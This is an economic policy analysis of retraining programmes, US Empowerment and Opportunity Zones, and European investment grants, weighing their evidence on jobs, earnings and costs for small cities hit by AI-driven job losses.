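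Skills clearly matter in San Antonio, where QUEST participants working in health care earned $20.01 an hour, compared with $13.84 for those in other jobs, though part of that gap reflects who managed to finish the programme. WorkAdvance is a better test, and there a credential was not enough to sustain higher earnings. All four sites raised the share of people with a credential in the chosen industry by at least 25 percentage points, but in Tulsa the gain in earnings disappeared.

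Placing people in the industry isn't enough either. After two years, all four sites had moved more people into their chosen fields than the control groups, but the jobs differed in their prospects. A job on an IT help desk, for example, can lead to better-paid technical work. Per Scholas also had more experience than the other three providers, having run most of its programme since 1998 with employers helping to shape the curriculum. But gaining experience during the trial didn't improve the other providers' results: people who enrolled in the second half gained no more by year seven than those who enrolled in the first. Experience may still matter, but an extra year of it evidently didn't bring the Tulsa programme up to the level of Per Scholas.

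Another possibility is that the provider mainly gets people into firms that pay well for the same work. If so, the gain should vanish when they leave those firms. The best evidence on this comes from Year Up.

### What tax records show about placement

Trials are expensive and cover few places, so Chetty and colleagues tried to reproduce their results from tax records. They trained a machine-learning model on adults who had not joined a programme, living in the same counties and of similar ages, to predict earnings from earlier pay, industry, family circumstances and neighbourhood. They then applied it to participants. The estimated effect of a programme is essentially

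$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i)\right)$

where $Y_i$ is what participant $i$ earned, $\hat{m}(X_i)$ is what the model predicts for a non-participant with the same history $X_i$, and $N$ is the number of participants. If a woman earns $38,000 and the model predicts $29,000 for someone like her, she adds $9,000 to the sum. A second step corrects for the model's own errors on similar non-participants.

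Across 37 trials, this method's typical error was $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials themselves, which have errors because their samples are small. Bias in older statistical methods was about two and a half times as large. For the main Year Up trial, the model estimated a gain of $10,116 a year, compared with the trial's own estimate of $9,627.

Chetty and colleagues used the method to produce 271 estimates of Year Up's effect, each for one site and one year of entry, and looked for what distinguished the best. The strongest predictor was the share of participants who had a full-time job in the target industry within four months of finishing. The average gain was about $3,000 a year where fewer than 31 per cent did, and about $10,200 where at least 80 per cent did. The curriculum was largely the same everywhere, so differences in teaching are unlikely to explain the gap.

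Placement may not be the cause, though. A city where IT firms are short of staff will have high placement rates and large gains whatever the provider does, and Chetty and colleagues say that local demand or the choice of participants could explain the pattern. Their analysis so far covers only Year Up, but they plan to extend it. Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has a stake in how well they work.

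The records suggest that a good first employer does not explain the whole earnings gain. Within five years, 90 per cent of participants had changed jobs, and they still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted. That is well below the gain in the trial, so the first employer may account for some of the benefit, although the two figures probably cover people who entered in different years.

The model is weaker for displaced workers because it uses earnings only up to the year before enrolment, so it can't account for a layoff that leads someone to enrol. In the trials this made little difference, because the control groups' earnings soon recovered. Long-serving workers' earnings can take much longer to recover. In the Washington State study, they were still well below their earlier peak four years after the layoff. For these workers, the model would probably overestimate what they would earn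 without training and so underestimate the benefit of the course.

### Why most copies failed

The Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA), in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, is the closest repeat of the QUEST experiment. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research, lists it among several adaptations of QUEST in Texas and Arizona. VIDA had more than 15 years' experience when its trial began, according to ACF's *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA)*, so it can't have failed because it was new.

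Rolston and Walton's *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA)* (2022) describes a trial with 958 applicants between 2011 and 2014, more than twice the size of QUEST's. After six years, VIDA had raised the share of people with longer college certificates or degrees by 12 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on earnings, according to Abt Global's *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement Six-Year Impact Report*.

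Texas Border Business (2025) nevertheless reported that VIDA participants' annual earnings typically rise by 300 per cent when they finish. Both findings can be true, because many participants would have earned much more a few years later anyway. QUEST's control group, for example, doubled its earnings in six years without the programme.

VIDA was one of ten programmes in two large federal evaluations. In *Impacts of 10 PACE and HPOG 1.0 Occupational Training Programs*, Juras, Gardiner and colleagues (2022) found that all ten increased the number of people with credentials, but only Year Up raised earnings after six years. They give several likely reasons. Control groups could often take the same courses at the same colleges. Many participants trained as nursing assistants or for other entry-level jobs, expecting to return for a better qualification, but most never did. In some programmes,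 a substantial share of the people who won a place took no training.

The first reason may apply to VIDA, but the second doesn't fit well, because VIDA did increase completion of longer qualifications. The local economy could be responsible, since a nursing diploma is worth more where several hospital groups compete for nurses. The trial can't test that, because everyone in it lived in the same region. Chance may also have inflated QUEST's result. With about 200 people in each group, the true effect could be a good deal smaller than the estimate, and researchers pay most attention to programmes whose trials came out well.

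### What a small city would need

In its first 25 years, QUEST served just over 6,000 people, or about 240 a year, in a metropolitan area of roughly two million. At the same rate per resident, a city of 150,000 would train 18 people a year. A college could place 18 students in its existing nursing classes, but so few students would hardly justify a separate course with its own instructors, counsellors and staff to deal with employers.

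A big layoff would raise demand for training, but perhaps not the number of suitable applicants. Programmes that work turn away about four in five applicants, according to the article by The Stochastic Parrot. At that rate, if 1,000 office workers lose their jobs and 300 apply, about 60 will get in. Some of the rest will lack the maths for a technical course, while others will have too good a chance of finding work without it. The provider could relax its entry criteria, but the trials would then be a poor guide to the results.

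Employers are the hardest part of these programmes for a small city to supply. San Antonio's hospitals had vacancies that local people couldn't fill, so a newly trained nurse took a post that might otherwise have gone to someone from another city or country. Janesville's new hospital, by contrast, had far more applicants than jobs. A small city may have only one hospital group, and if it freezes hiring in the year a class graduates, those graduates may have nowhere else nearby to work. Even if it keeps hiring, it will eventually have enough technicians, and later graduates will have to move away or displace other workers. Neither the trials nor the tax-record estimates measure the harm to displaced workers, since both rely on the assumption that training one person leaves everyone else's earnings unchanged.

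Several small cities could share a programme, with one provider serving employers across a region. This would provide more vacancies and applicants, but trainees would have to drive further, which is harder for those with children or old cars. The results from northeast Ohio suggest that such partnerships are workable, but not that they raise average earnings.

### What new programmes will reveal

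*What works in supporting people to retrain at the local level* (Bryan, 2026), published in November by the Learning and Work Institute, is a British rapid evidence assessment of local retraining programmes across OECD countries for people from 16 to state pension age. This kind of review is quicker and less exhaustive than a full systematic review. It describes what works and assesses the strength of the evidence for individual programme features. That gives local officials some help in choosing what to copy, because a trial usually tests a whole package. QUEST's results, for example, can't show whether the weekly meetings, the tuition money or the contacts with hospitals made the difference. For the same reason, a feature that appears in every successful programme may still have weak evidence behind it.

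More trials are under way, including one of Per Scholas outside New York. Abt Global, the research firm where Juras and colleagues did their work, is leading a five-year evaluation of sector programmes with the Labor Department.

RAISE US, the largest new effort aimed at AI, is a non-profit started in June 2026 with more than $500 million by Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. It plans to pilot training and incentives for workers to change careers, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) describes the pilots but mentions no randomised trial or other evaluation. One may well follow, since the advisers include David Autor and Raj Chetty. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which is a good reason to have outsiders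 evaluate the results.

At QUEST's cost of about $16,000 a person, $500 million would train roughly 31,000 people, so the evidence the pilots give other funders may matter more than the training places themselves. Where a pilot has more applicants than places, choosing trainees by lottery would add little to its cost. To find out whether trainees take jobs from their neighbours, RAISE US would also have to randomly vary the number of training places across cities, as the French researchers did with job-search help.

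## Tax relief for poor areas: Empowerment Zones and Opportunity Zones

Retraining does little for a city without vacancies, so governments also try to draw employers into struggling areas by taxing them less there. In the United States, Empowerment Zones began in 1994 and paid employers to hire people who lived in the zone. Opportunity Zones, which began in 2018, cut taxes for investors whether or not they hire anyone.

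Empowerment Zones, the older programme, have had better results than Opportunity Zones. Jobs in the first Empowerment Zones rose by 12 to 21 per cent, and residents who worked in the zones earned more, though the evidence comes from only six large cities. Opportunity Zones have also gained jobs, but few went to residents, and neighbouring poor areas seem to have lost almost as many jobs as the zones gained.

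### How the two tax breaks work

In 1993 Congress invited cities to propose zones made up of poor census tracts, small areas that usually contain about 4,000 people. The federal housing department chose zones in Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York and Philadelphia (with neighbouring Camden). The average zone had 113,000 residents, nearly half of them in poverty.

An employer in the zone could claim a tax credit of 20 per cent of the first $15,000 in annual wages for each employee who both lived and worked there. A laundry with ten such workers, each earning at least $15,000, would save $30,000 a year, but it would get no credit for workers who commuted from outside the zone. Each zone also got $100 million in federal block grants, which it could spend on things like business advice, training, housing and infrastructure.

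Opportunity Zones let investors defer capital gains tax on a profit, such as one from selling shares, by putting the gain into a special fund. The fund must hold at least 90 per cent of its assets in zone businesses or property. After five years, part of the original gain becomes exempt from tax. After ten years, the investor owes no tax on any growth in the new investment. If $1 million grows to $1.8 million, this last exemption saves $160,000 at a tax rate of 20 per cent.

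The tax saving depends on the profit, not the number of jobs. A hotel with 80 staff and a storage depot with two would earn their investors the same relief if they grew equally in value. The most profitable projects get the most help, and investors would often have backed those anyway.

### What happened in the first Empowerment Zones

Economists have traditionally doubted that tax relief for a place helps the people in it. If firms there pay more, newcomers should move in and push up rents until landlords have captured the benefit. Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013), in *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy*, set out when this should happen. In simplified form, a person who lives in neighbourhood $j$ and works in neighbourhood $k$ gets

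$u = w_{jk} - r_j - c_{jk} + a_j + \varepsilon$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ the rent, $c$ the cost of commuting, $a$ the value of local amenities and $\varepsilon$ the person's own attachment to that combination of home and job. If everyone had the same tastes, a $3,000 pay rise would attract people until rents had gone up by $3,000. If most people have strong preferences about where they live, few will move and residents will keep most of the rise.

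To find out which was closer to the truth, the economists needed to compare the zones with similar areas that had not received the money. They got 73 of the 78 original applications through freedom of information law, then compared 234 zone tracts with 1,429 tracts in areas that the government rejected or chose only later. City governments had nominated all of these areas, so they probably had similar problems and ambitions. After the economists gave more weight to the comparison tracts that most resembled the zones, the two groups had similar trends before 1994.

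By 2000, the zones had an estimated 12 to 21 per cent more jobs than the comparison areas implied they would otherwise have had, depending on the data and the adjustments. Residents held about 15 per cent more of the jobs in the zone, although the margin of error just includes zero. Weekly pay for residents who worked in the zone was 8 to 13 per cent higher. Rents and population hardly changed, so landlords don't seem to have gained much through higher rents. Homeowners reported that their houses had risen in value by over a quarter, but recent movers, who had a better idea of the market, reported much smaller gains.

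The government paid $55 million in wage credits in 2000. Busso and colleagues estimated that the programme raised workers' pay by $296 million a year, but only $109 million of that went to residents who worked in the zone, the only group whose pay clearly rose. The rest comes from small estimated gains for other groups, and those gains could be zero. In a pessimistic scenario, the total falls to about $38 million.

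Their estimate of the credit's economic waste is fairly low. They assumed that it raised employment in the firms using it by 25 per cent. An employer would have taken on the first extra worker for a tiny subsidy and the last only for the full amount, so on average about half the subsidy for the extra jobs is waste. In millions of dollars, the loss is

$\frac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times 55 \approx 6.9$

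or 13 per cent of the spending. With less favourable assumptions, including the harm from raising the tax to pay for it, the loss could reach 48 per cent. These figures do not measure deadweight. If employment rose by 25 per cent, four-fifths of the subsidised jobs would have existed without the credit. Economists count the money spent on those jobs as a transfer, which here seems to have gone largely into residents' wages.

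About 38,000 residents worked in the zones in 2000, so a 15 per cent increase means roughly 5,000 extra jobs for residents. The credits cost about $11,000 a year for each of these jobs. Adding the $400 million of grants spent by then, spread over six years, raises this to about $24,000, although the grants also paid for parks, housing and other things that have value in themselves. Busso and colleagues could not show whether the grants were worth the money. If the grants made all the zones' workers just 0.5 per cent more productive, the gain would be $75 million a year, but the researchers could not distinguish an effect that small from zero.

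### Why studies of state zones found less

Many states have run their own enterprise zones, usually with smaller tax breaks for firms. Neumark and Simpson reviewed the research in *Place-Based Policies* (2014) and called the evidence on enterprise zones "very mixed". Many studies find little or no effect on employment. Economists have disagreed even about the same data, as when Neumark and Young re-analysed a 2011 study by Ham and others that had found benefits.

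Part of the explanation is probably that the federal programme was much more generous. A state tax break worth a few hundred dollars a worker may change very few hiring decisions, and few state zones came with grants close to $100 million. Any firm that meets the rules can usually claim a zone tax break, which means much of the money may go to firms that haven't changed their plans.

The choice of comparison area also affects the estimates, because officials don't pick zones at random. Some pick places in steep decline, which makes the policy look worse than it is, while others pick places that have already begun to recover, which makes it look better. Busso and colleagues dealt with this better than most by comparing the zones with other areas that had applied to become zones.

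But their study may still overstate the zones' benefits, because it compared them with areas that were mostly in other cities. If a firm moved half a mile to get the credit, the comparison would include the zone's gain but miss the loss to the firm's old neighbourhood. Hanson and Rohlin later found that areas near Empowerment Zones did lose business. The 1990s boom also helped the six zones, and with so few zones, chance could have had a large effect on the results.

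A newer review by Freedman and Neumark puts more emphasis on design. According to Coughter's 2026 summary of the review for SSTI, an American economic development organisation, financial incentives for developing a distressed area are rarely enough on their own.

### Jobs in a zone and jobs for the people who live there

The first studies of Opportunity Zones seemed to contradict each other. Freedman, Khanna and Neumark (2021), in *JUE Insight*, found little or no improvement in residents' employment, earnings or poverty in the first year and a half. Their estimates ruled out a rise of more than 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate. Arefeva, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Capital Gains Taxes on Business Creation and Employment*, found that employment grew 3.0 to 4.5 percentage points more over two years in metropolitan zones than in comparable tracts.

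The first team counted employed residents of the zones, while the second counted jobs at businesses located there. Suppose a warehouse with 100 workers opens in a zone and four of them live in that zone. The second team's count rises by 100, but the first team's rises by at most four. If a developer then builds flats there and 12 accountants with jobs downtown move in, the first team's count rises by 12, although no existing resident has found work.

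*Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones* (Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark, 2025) uses administrative records of where people live and work to count both employed residents and jobs in each zone. It compares 6,781 zones with 20,296 poor tracts that were eligible but not chosen. Governors had tended to pick tracts that were already improving, so the economists gave more weight to comparison tracts with similar earlier trends. Without this adjustment, designation seemed to have no effect on the number of jobs in a zone. With it, the estimated effect was an average increase of 1.3 per cent over 2019 to 2022.

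The table applies their estimates to the average zone, which had about 2,800 jobs before the programme.

| Where the workers live | Jobs in the zone before | Effect of designation | Approximate change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tract | 119 | −0.5% (could be zero) | −1 |
| Other Opportunity Zones | 363 | +1.7% | +6 |
| Other low-income tracts | 768 | +0.4% (could be zero) | +3 |
| Better-off tracts | 1,490 | +1.9% | +28 |

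Residents held only 4 per cent of the jobs in their own tract to begin with, and they got none of the extra jobs. More than three-quarters of those jobs went to people from better-off areas.

The number of employed residents rose by 0.8 per cent, or about 12 people in the average zone. But the additional jobs were outside the zones, and many of these workers were probably new arrivals. After designation, the share of residents with a degree and the share who had moved in within the past year both rose slightly. Median earnings didn't change, and the poverty rate rose by about half a percentage point compared with similar tracts. The survey data behind these last results are weaker than the job records, because they are five-year averages and may reflect earlier trends.

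When Freedman and colleagues removed adjacent tracts from the comparison group, the zones' job gain fell to 0.9 per cent, and they found that low-income tracts next to a zone lost 0.8 per cent of their jobs. Applied to 2017 totals of 21.0 million jobs in the zones and 19.5 million in those adjacent tracts, these percentages amount to a gain of about 189,000 jobs and a loss of about 156,000, or 83 per cent as many. Arefeva and colleagues, who used different data and a shorter period, found that adjacent tracts gained jobs. The size of the displacement is therefore less certain than the finding that residents got few of the jobs.

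NBER's *Employment Outcomes in Opportunity Zones* (2026) estimates the lost tax revenue at $8.2 billion for 2020 to 2024, or about $1.6 billion a year. That is roughly $8,700 a year for each job added in a zone, but $50,000 a year for each net job after subtracting jobs lost in neighbouring tracts. When better-off neighbouring tracts are also included, the estimated losses exceed the gains, so there is no cost per net job to calculate. These figures exclude the tax exemption for investments held for ten years, which can't cost the Treasury anything until 2028.

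Effects may be larger than average in the zones that attracted money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Opportunity Zones Round Two Selection Process* (2026), two Treasury economists found that investors put about $44 billion into the zones from 2018 to 2020. A tenth of the zones got 84 per cent of it, and about half got nothing. Around 60 per cent of the money went into property, and better-off zones were more likely to receive investment.

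### The new zones from January 2027

Congress made Opportunity Zones permanent in its 2025 tax law, with governors choosing new zones every ten years. The law tightened the income test, so a tract now generally qualifies if its median family income is no more than 70 per cent of the metropolitan or state figure, down from 80 per cent. A tract with at least 20 per cent poverty can still qualify, but not if its median income is well above the area's. The law also stopped governors from adding better-off tracts next to poor ones, but it did not add a hiring condition.

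Rural areas get more generous terms. Investors who hold a stake for five years in a fund with at least 90 per cent of its assets in rural zones can exclude 30 per cent of their original gain from tax, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. On a gain of $1 million taxed at 20 per cent, that saves $60,000 instead of $20,000. Investors who buy an existing rural building also have to spend only half as much on improving it as they would elsewhere.

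On November 5, 2026, the Treasury designated 6,576 new zones, 2,594 of them rural, as Betz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin names new economic Opportunity Zones to spur private investment*. They take effect on January 1, 2027. The Treasury accepted every tract that governors nominated, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury, IRS Designate Over 6,500 Opportunity Zones Effective January 2027* (2026). Most of the old zones keep their status until the end of 2028, so the two sets will overlap for two years.

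The government says the Opportunity Zone tax breaks have brought in more than $110 billion of private investment since 2017 (JC Post, *Treasury, IRS announce Opportunity Zones designations for 6,500 communities*, 2026). That total includes projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

The rural terms seem unlikely to create many jobs. Freedman and colleagues found that jobs rose by about 3 per cent in first-round urban zones, but they found no gain in rural ones. Neither the higher poverty in urban zones nor their tendency to be close together explained the difference. A larger tax break could help if rural zones attracted too little money, but it may not if the money they did attract created fewer jobs.

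Many small cities won't qualify for the rural terms. The law excludes towns with more than 50,000 people and the built-up areas around them, so Janesville, with 63,000, is too large. The study uses a similar cut-off for its urban group, which puts Janesville in the same category as Chicago. The 3 per cent gain is therefore weak evidence about small cities, because it could come entirely from large ones.

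### From a neighbourhood to a small city

A zone of 4,000 people is a poor model for a city of 150,000, because most people work outside their own neighbourhood but most residents of a small city work in or around it. If a subsidised employer opened in such a city, local people would get a much larger share of the jobs than the 4 per cent that residents get in an average Opportunity Zone.

If a printing firm with 40 staff moves a mile to get into a zone, the zone gains 40 jobs and the city gains none. Because of this displacement, much of the growth found in a study of census tracts could disappear in a study of whole cities. But a study of tracts can also miss benefits elsewhere in the city, such as multiplier jobs or the property tax that a new factory pays.

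The average Empowerment Zone had as many residents as a small city, but each zone was part of a much larger labour market, and nearly four-fifths of employed residents worked outside the zone. In a small city, an employer that wanted the credit would have fewer applicants to choose from, and residents who didn't benefit would find fewer jobs elsewhere.

Most states have too few Opportunity Zones to cover all their struggling small cities. They can nominate only a quarter of their eligible census tracts, although states with 25 or fewer eligible tracts, such as Vermont and Wyoming, can nominate all of them. Governors also tend to spread the zones out. Alabama's 141 new zones are in 66 counties, or about two per county (Newsroom America, *Treasury and IRS Approve 141 New Alabama Opportunity Zones*, 2026). By comparison, a city of 150,000 has nearly 40 tracts.

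The timetable is also badly suited to sudden job losses. Officials chose the first zones in 2018 using income data from 2011 to 2015. If an insurer in a small city replaced 800 office workers with AI in 2028, the workers' neighbourhoods might not look poor in the data for several years, and the governor couldn't nominate those neighbourhoods until the next round, for zones that start in 2037. Many of the workers would live in middle-income areas that might never qualify. A wage credit for hiring any city resident could reach them sooner, but the evidence for such credits comes from very poor neighbourhoods in big cities, where wages were low enough for $3,000 to make a difference.

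## Investment grants to firms in Britain and Germany

An investment grant pays part of what a firm spends on buildings or equipment in an eligible area. Britain and Germany have both run such schemes for decades. When the maximum grant in a British area rose by ten percentage points of a project's cost, manufacturing employment there rose by about 10 per cent, with the whole gain coming from small firms. Estimates for eastern Germany imply an employment effect of the same size.

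Neither scheme was a response to automation, and either could speed it up, since firms can use a machinery grant to buy robots that replace workers. Studies of factory equipment have mostly found that subsidised firms hire more people. But a US study that tracked computers found that firms cut routine jobs, which is a bad sign for office workers facing AI.

### How the grants work and who limits them

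From the early 1970s, Britain's Regional Selective Assistance (RSA) gave grants to firms in "Assisted Areas", which typically had low incomes and high unemployment. Firms had to pay 65 per cent of a project's cost themselves and show how it would create jobs, according to What Works Growth's *Area based initiatives UK's Regional Selective Assistance (RSA) programme*. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets, which limited displacement.

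Germany's GRW scheme is a joint federal and state programme that began in 1969. After reunification most of the money went to the east, where firms received an average of €1.8 billion a year between 1991 and 2016. *Direct, Spillover and Welfare Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies* (Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel, 2021) reports that a plant had to invest at least 50 per cent more than its recent annual depreciation or increase its workforce by at least 15 per cent. It also had to earn at least half its revenue outside the county. Most states had money left over, so a project that met the rules usually got its grant. Since January 2023, the scheme has also been able to fund local services that make a place more attractive to business, according to the German economics ministry's *Federation and Länder adopt comprehensive reform of regional economic assistance* (BMWK, 2022).

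The European Union limits these grants so that its members don't outbid one another for the same factory. For each country, it approves a map that shows which areas are eligible and the maximum share of an investment that a grant can cover. Medium-sized firms can get 10 percentage points more and small firms 20 more, as Wired-Gov's *State aid* explains for the French map. On Germany's map for 2022 to 2027, most areas have a basic limit of 10 or 15 per cent, according to IEU Monitoring, a news site on EU policy. Where the limit is 15 per cent, a small firm could get up to €700,000 towards a €2 million workshop, and a large firm up to €300,000.

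Like the list of Opportunity Zones, the maps are slow to reflect sudden job losses. The EU chose areas for the current maps using GDP figures from 2016 to 2018 and unemployment figures from 2017 to 2019, according to CMS's *The European Commission adopts its revised Regional State Aid Guidelines*. A review in 2023 let Germany raise the limits in Saarlouis, where GDP per head had fallen, and in Saalfeld-Rudolstadt, which had lost population (IEU Monitoring (2023)). A town that lost its main employer after the review would generally have to wait for the next map.

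### Britain: a change in the rules as an experiment

As with enterprise zones, a simple comparison with other areas is misleading, because the grants go to places that are already struggling. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, avoided this problem by using changes in the EU rules on which areas are eligible. If the EU gives more weight to unemployment and less to income, for example, a town with high unemployment and fairly high income can become eligible even though nothing in the town has changed. They used only the part of each area's eligibility that came from such rule changes, much as Hyman used the luck of getting a lenient investigator.

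Areas that became eligible for higher grants gained jobs, and their unemployment fell. *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2012), an earlier version of the paper by Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, reported that most of the extra manufacturing jobs were matched by a fall in unemployment. It found no sign that other plants in the area or ineligible areas nearby lost jobs as a result. Residents did much better than in Opportunity Zones, where commuters from better-off areas took most of the new jobs.

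The 2012 version found that grants did not lead firms with more than about 150 employees to expand. A large company can usually borrow, and it may have chosen the site before it applied for a grant. Paying for investment that would have happened anyway, known as deadweight, is a serious problem for a small city because its leaders will be most tempted to subsidise the one large employer they are afraid of losing. American states often negotiate with such companies one at a time.

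The grants raised investment and employment in existing firms but did not raise productivity, the amount firms produced from a given amount of labour and equipment. A firm that grows without becoming more productive may struggle to keep its extra workers if competitors improve.

### Germany: what happened when the rates fell

Siegloch and colleagues studied the opposite change, since the maximum grant rates in eastern Germany mostly fell. When two or three maximum rates applied at once, economically weaker counties got the higher ones.

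| Period | Plants with up to 50 workers | 51 to 250 workers | Over 250 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1996 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 1997–2006 | 50% or 43% | 50% or 43% | 35% or 28% |
| 2007–2010 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 2011–2013 | 50% or 40% | 40% or 30% | 30% or 20% |
| 2014–2017 | 40%, 35% or 30% | 30%, 25% or 20% | 20%, 15% or 10% |
| From 2018 | 40% or 30% | 30% or 20% | 20% or 10% |

Some of the cuts had causes outside the counties. In 2011, 18 counties lost the highest rates because poorer countries had joined the EU, which lowered its average income and made these counties look richer by comparison. In 2014, nine counties on the Polish border kept higher rates than most of the others because EU rules limit the gap in rates between neighbouring regions in different countries.

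The economists compared plants in counties in the same state whose rates had changed by different amounts. They focused on 55 counties near the line between higher and lower rates, where economic conditions were fairly similar. Before the cuts, investment and employment had followed similar trends in both groups.

For each percentage point cut from the maximum rate, total investment was 6.7 per cent lower after ten years and manufacturing employment was 1 per cent lower. If the effect is proportional, a ten-point cut would leave a county that had 10,000 factory jobs with about 1,000 fewer. Plants mostly shrank instead of closing, and wages hardly changed. When the maximum rate increased in about half the counties in 2007, employment rose by a similar amount.

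The losses spread to firms that could not get the grants. For each manufacturing job lost, another 0.64 jobs were lost in shops and construction, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 1.87. Councils raised their business and property taxes, probably because they had lost revenue and couldn't easily cut spending. Factories elsewhere that traded heavily with the affected counties also lost some jobs. But Siegloch and colleagues found no sign that jobs moved to neighbouring counties in the same labour market.

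These two studies are among the strongest tests of any policy for local employment. Many areas gained or lost eligibility on several occasions, under rules that local officials hadn't written, whereas the research on the first Empowerment Zones depends on six cities. Both teams also counted jobs across whole areas, so a grant that only moved workers from one local firm to another would have shown no effect. The areas are also a useful size for studying small cities. Eastern Germany outside Berlin has about 12.5 million people in 76 counties, or roughly 165,000 per county.

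The results may not apply to more prosperous regions. Siegloch and colleagues cite a study by Brachert, Dettmann and Titze, which used different data and methods and found no significant effect of GRW in western Germany. Much of eastern Germany's industry had collapsed after reunification, leaving unemployed factory workers and empty sites that a prosperous area would lack. Data protection law prevented Siegloch and colleagues from matching grants to individual plants, so they couldn't check whether large German companies took the money without expanding, as large British ones did.

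### What a job cost

The 2012 version of the British study put the cost per job at $6,300. An earlier version of the German study put it at about €44,000 counting only manufacturing jobs, and about €24,000 after adding jobs in shops and construction and jobs in other counties. The final German version, *Spillover, Efficiency, and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies* (Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel, 2025), puts it at about $19,000.

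The German figures, though, seem to be the price of one year's work rather than a lasting job. In the 2021 version, the net cost to government was €1.594 billion, which at €44,412 a job is about 36,000 jobs. The workers' extra take-home pay came to €784 million, or about €22,000 each, roughly what a factory worker in eastern Germany would take home in a year. On that reading, keeping one more person in a factory for ten years costs over €400,000, or about €240,000 if the other jobs are real.

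The estimate of extra jobs outside manufacturing is less certain. Manufacturing made up 18 per cent of employment in these counties, so a 1 per cent fall in manufacturing jobs removes 0.18 per cent of all jobs. Total employment fell by about 0.2 per cent, which leaves little room for the loss of a further 0.64 jobs elsewhere per factory job lost. Perhaps other industries took on some of the people who would have worked in shops and construction, or the estimates may be too imprecise to add up. A council making its own estimate should probably start from the higher cost.

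Siegloch and colleagues also compared the grants with other ways of helping people, by dividing the benefit to workers by the net cost to government:

$\frac{784}{1{,}594} \approx 0.5$

So each euro gave workers about 50 cents. The figure rises to 96 cents when jobs in other sectors and counties are included, compared with 79 cents for cash payments to people on low incomes and 61 cents for unemployment insurance. The margin of error for the grants runs from 47 cents to €2.22, so this doesn't show that they are better value. The method also counts a euro of wages the same as a euro of benefits, although people give up time to earn wages.

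### Whether the grants speed up automation

Under either scheme, officials could approve grants for labour-saving machines. Britain's RSA could help a firm to "modernize or rationalize" its business, according to Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues' *Online Appendix to “Some causal effects of an industrial policy”*, and rationalising a factory often means running it with fewer people. In Germany, a plant that invested enough could qualify without hiring anyone.

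Cheaper machines affect routine workers in two ways. They can do some of the workers' tasks, but they also lower the firm's costs, so that it sells more and needs more staff. Tuzel and Zhang (2018), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, use a model that includes both effects. Leaving out jobs such as cleaning and driving, which they assume machines don't affect, a firm's output is

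$Y = L_S^{\alpha}\left(L_R^{\mu} + K^{\mu}\right)^{\beta/\mu}$

where $L_S$ is skilled labour, $L_R$ is routine labour, $K$ is equipment, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much skilled work and routine tasks contribute to output. The important term is $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when machines can more easily stand in for routine workers. A subsidy for equipment always increases skilled jobs in this model. It reduces routine jobs only if $\mu > \beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the threshold is about 0.57, and below it the firm expands enough to hire more routine workers as well.

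The German factories seem to have been below the threshold. When the grant rates fell, firms cut investment, almost entirely in equipment, and employment fell too. If the grants had mainly paid for machines that replaced people, cutting the grants should have saved jobs. Most of the lost jobs were held by medium-skilled workers, who make up about 80 per cent of the manufacturing workforce.

Evidence from Finland shows in more detail what firms bought. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) examines grants, part-funded by the EU, that helped small and medium-sized manufacturers buy robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools. A typical grant was €80,000 and covered 15 to 35 per cent of the cost. The economists compared successful applicants with rejected ones. Because officials might have picked the firms with the best prospects,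 they trained a computer model on the officials' written assessments to estimate each firm's chance of approval, and adjusted for it.

Firms that got a grant employed 23 per cent more people than they otherwise would have. The share of production workers and the average level of education among staff didn't change. In their applications, 74 per cent of firms mentioned expansion and only 14 per cent gave reasons to do with their workforce. One firm, which makes pistons for industrial engines, bought a robotic arm and a machine tool because it couldn't make the latest pistons with its old equipment. The arm took over some tasks, but the firm grew.

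These firms make specialised parts in small batches, so a new machine often lets them offer a new product. A plant that makes millions of identical parts has more reason to use a robot to cut labour costs. Hirvonen and colleagues warn against generalising their results to such plants. They also found that the few firms that specifically set out to automate came to need more skilled workers.

American tax breaks for equipment have had similar effects in factories. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, found that letting manufacturers deduct the cost of equipment sooner raised investment and employment, especially of the production workers who use the machines. As in Britain, productivity didn't rise. Garrett, Ohrn and Suarez Serrato, in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, studied whole local labour markets and estimated a cost of $53,000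 per job. But employment rose only at first and then levelled off, while the amount of equipment kept growing. Garrett and colleagues concluded that firms find it easier to replace workers with machines over time.

Tuzel and Zhang found the clearest evidence of harm. They studied a US tax break that lets small businesses deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once, up to a limit. Some states adopted increases in the limit for their own taxes and others didn't, and large firms were ineligible everywhere, so Tuzel and Zhang could compare small and large firms in both kinds of state. When a state raised its limit by $250,000, eligible firms bought more computers and increased their skilled staff by about 3.5 per cent. Over the next three years, they cut routine jobs, such as those of bank tellers and assembly-line workers, by 6 per cent. Their total employment barely changed.

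The type of equipment probably explains much of the difference. Hirvonen and colleagues found that, among Finnish manufacturers outside the grant programme, industries that invested more in IT had shifted towards educated workers, while those that invested more in machinery had not. This is only a correlation, but it fits the American results. An insurer that used a grant to install AI for claims processing would be more like the firms that bought computers than the piston maker.

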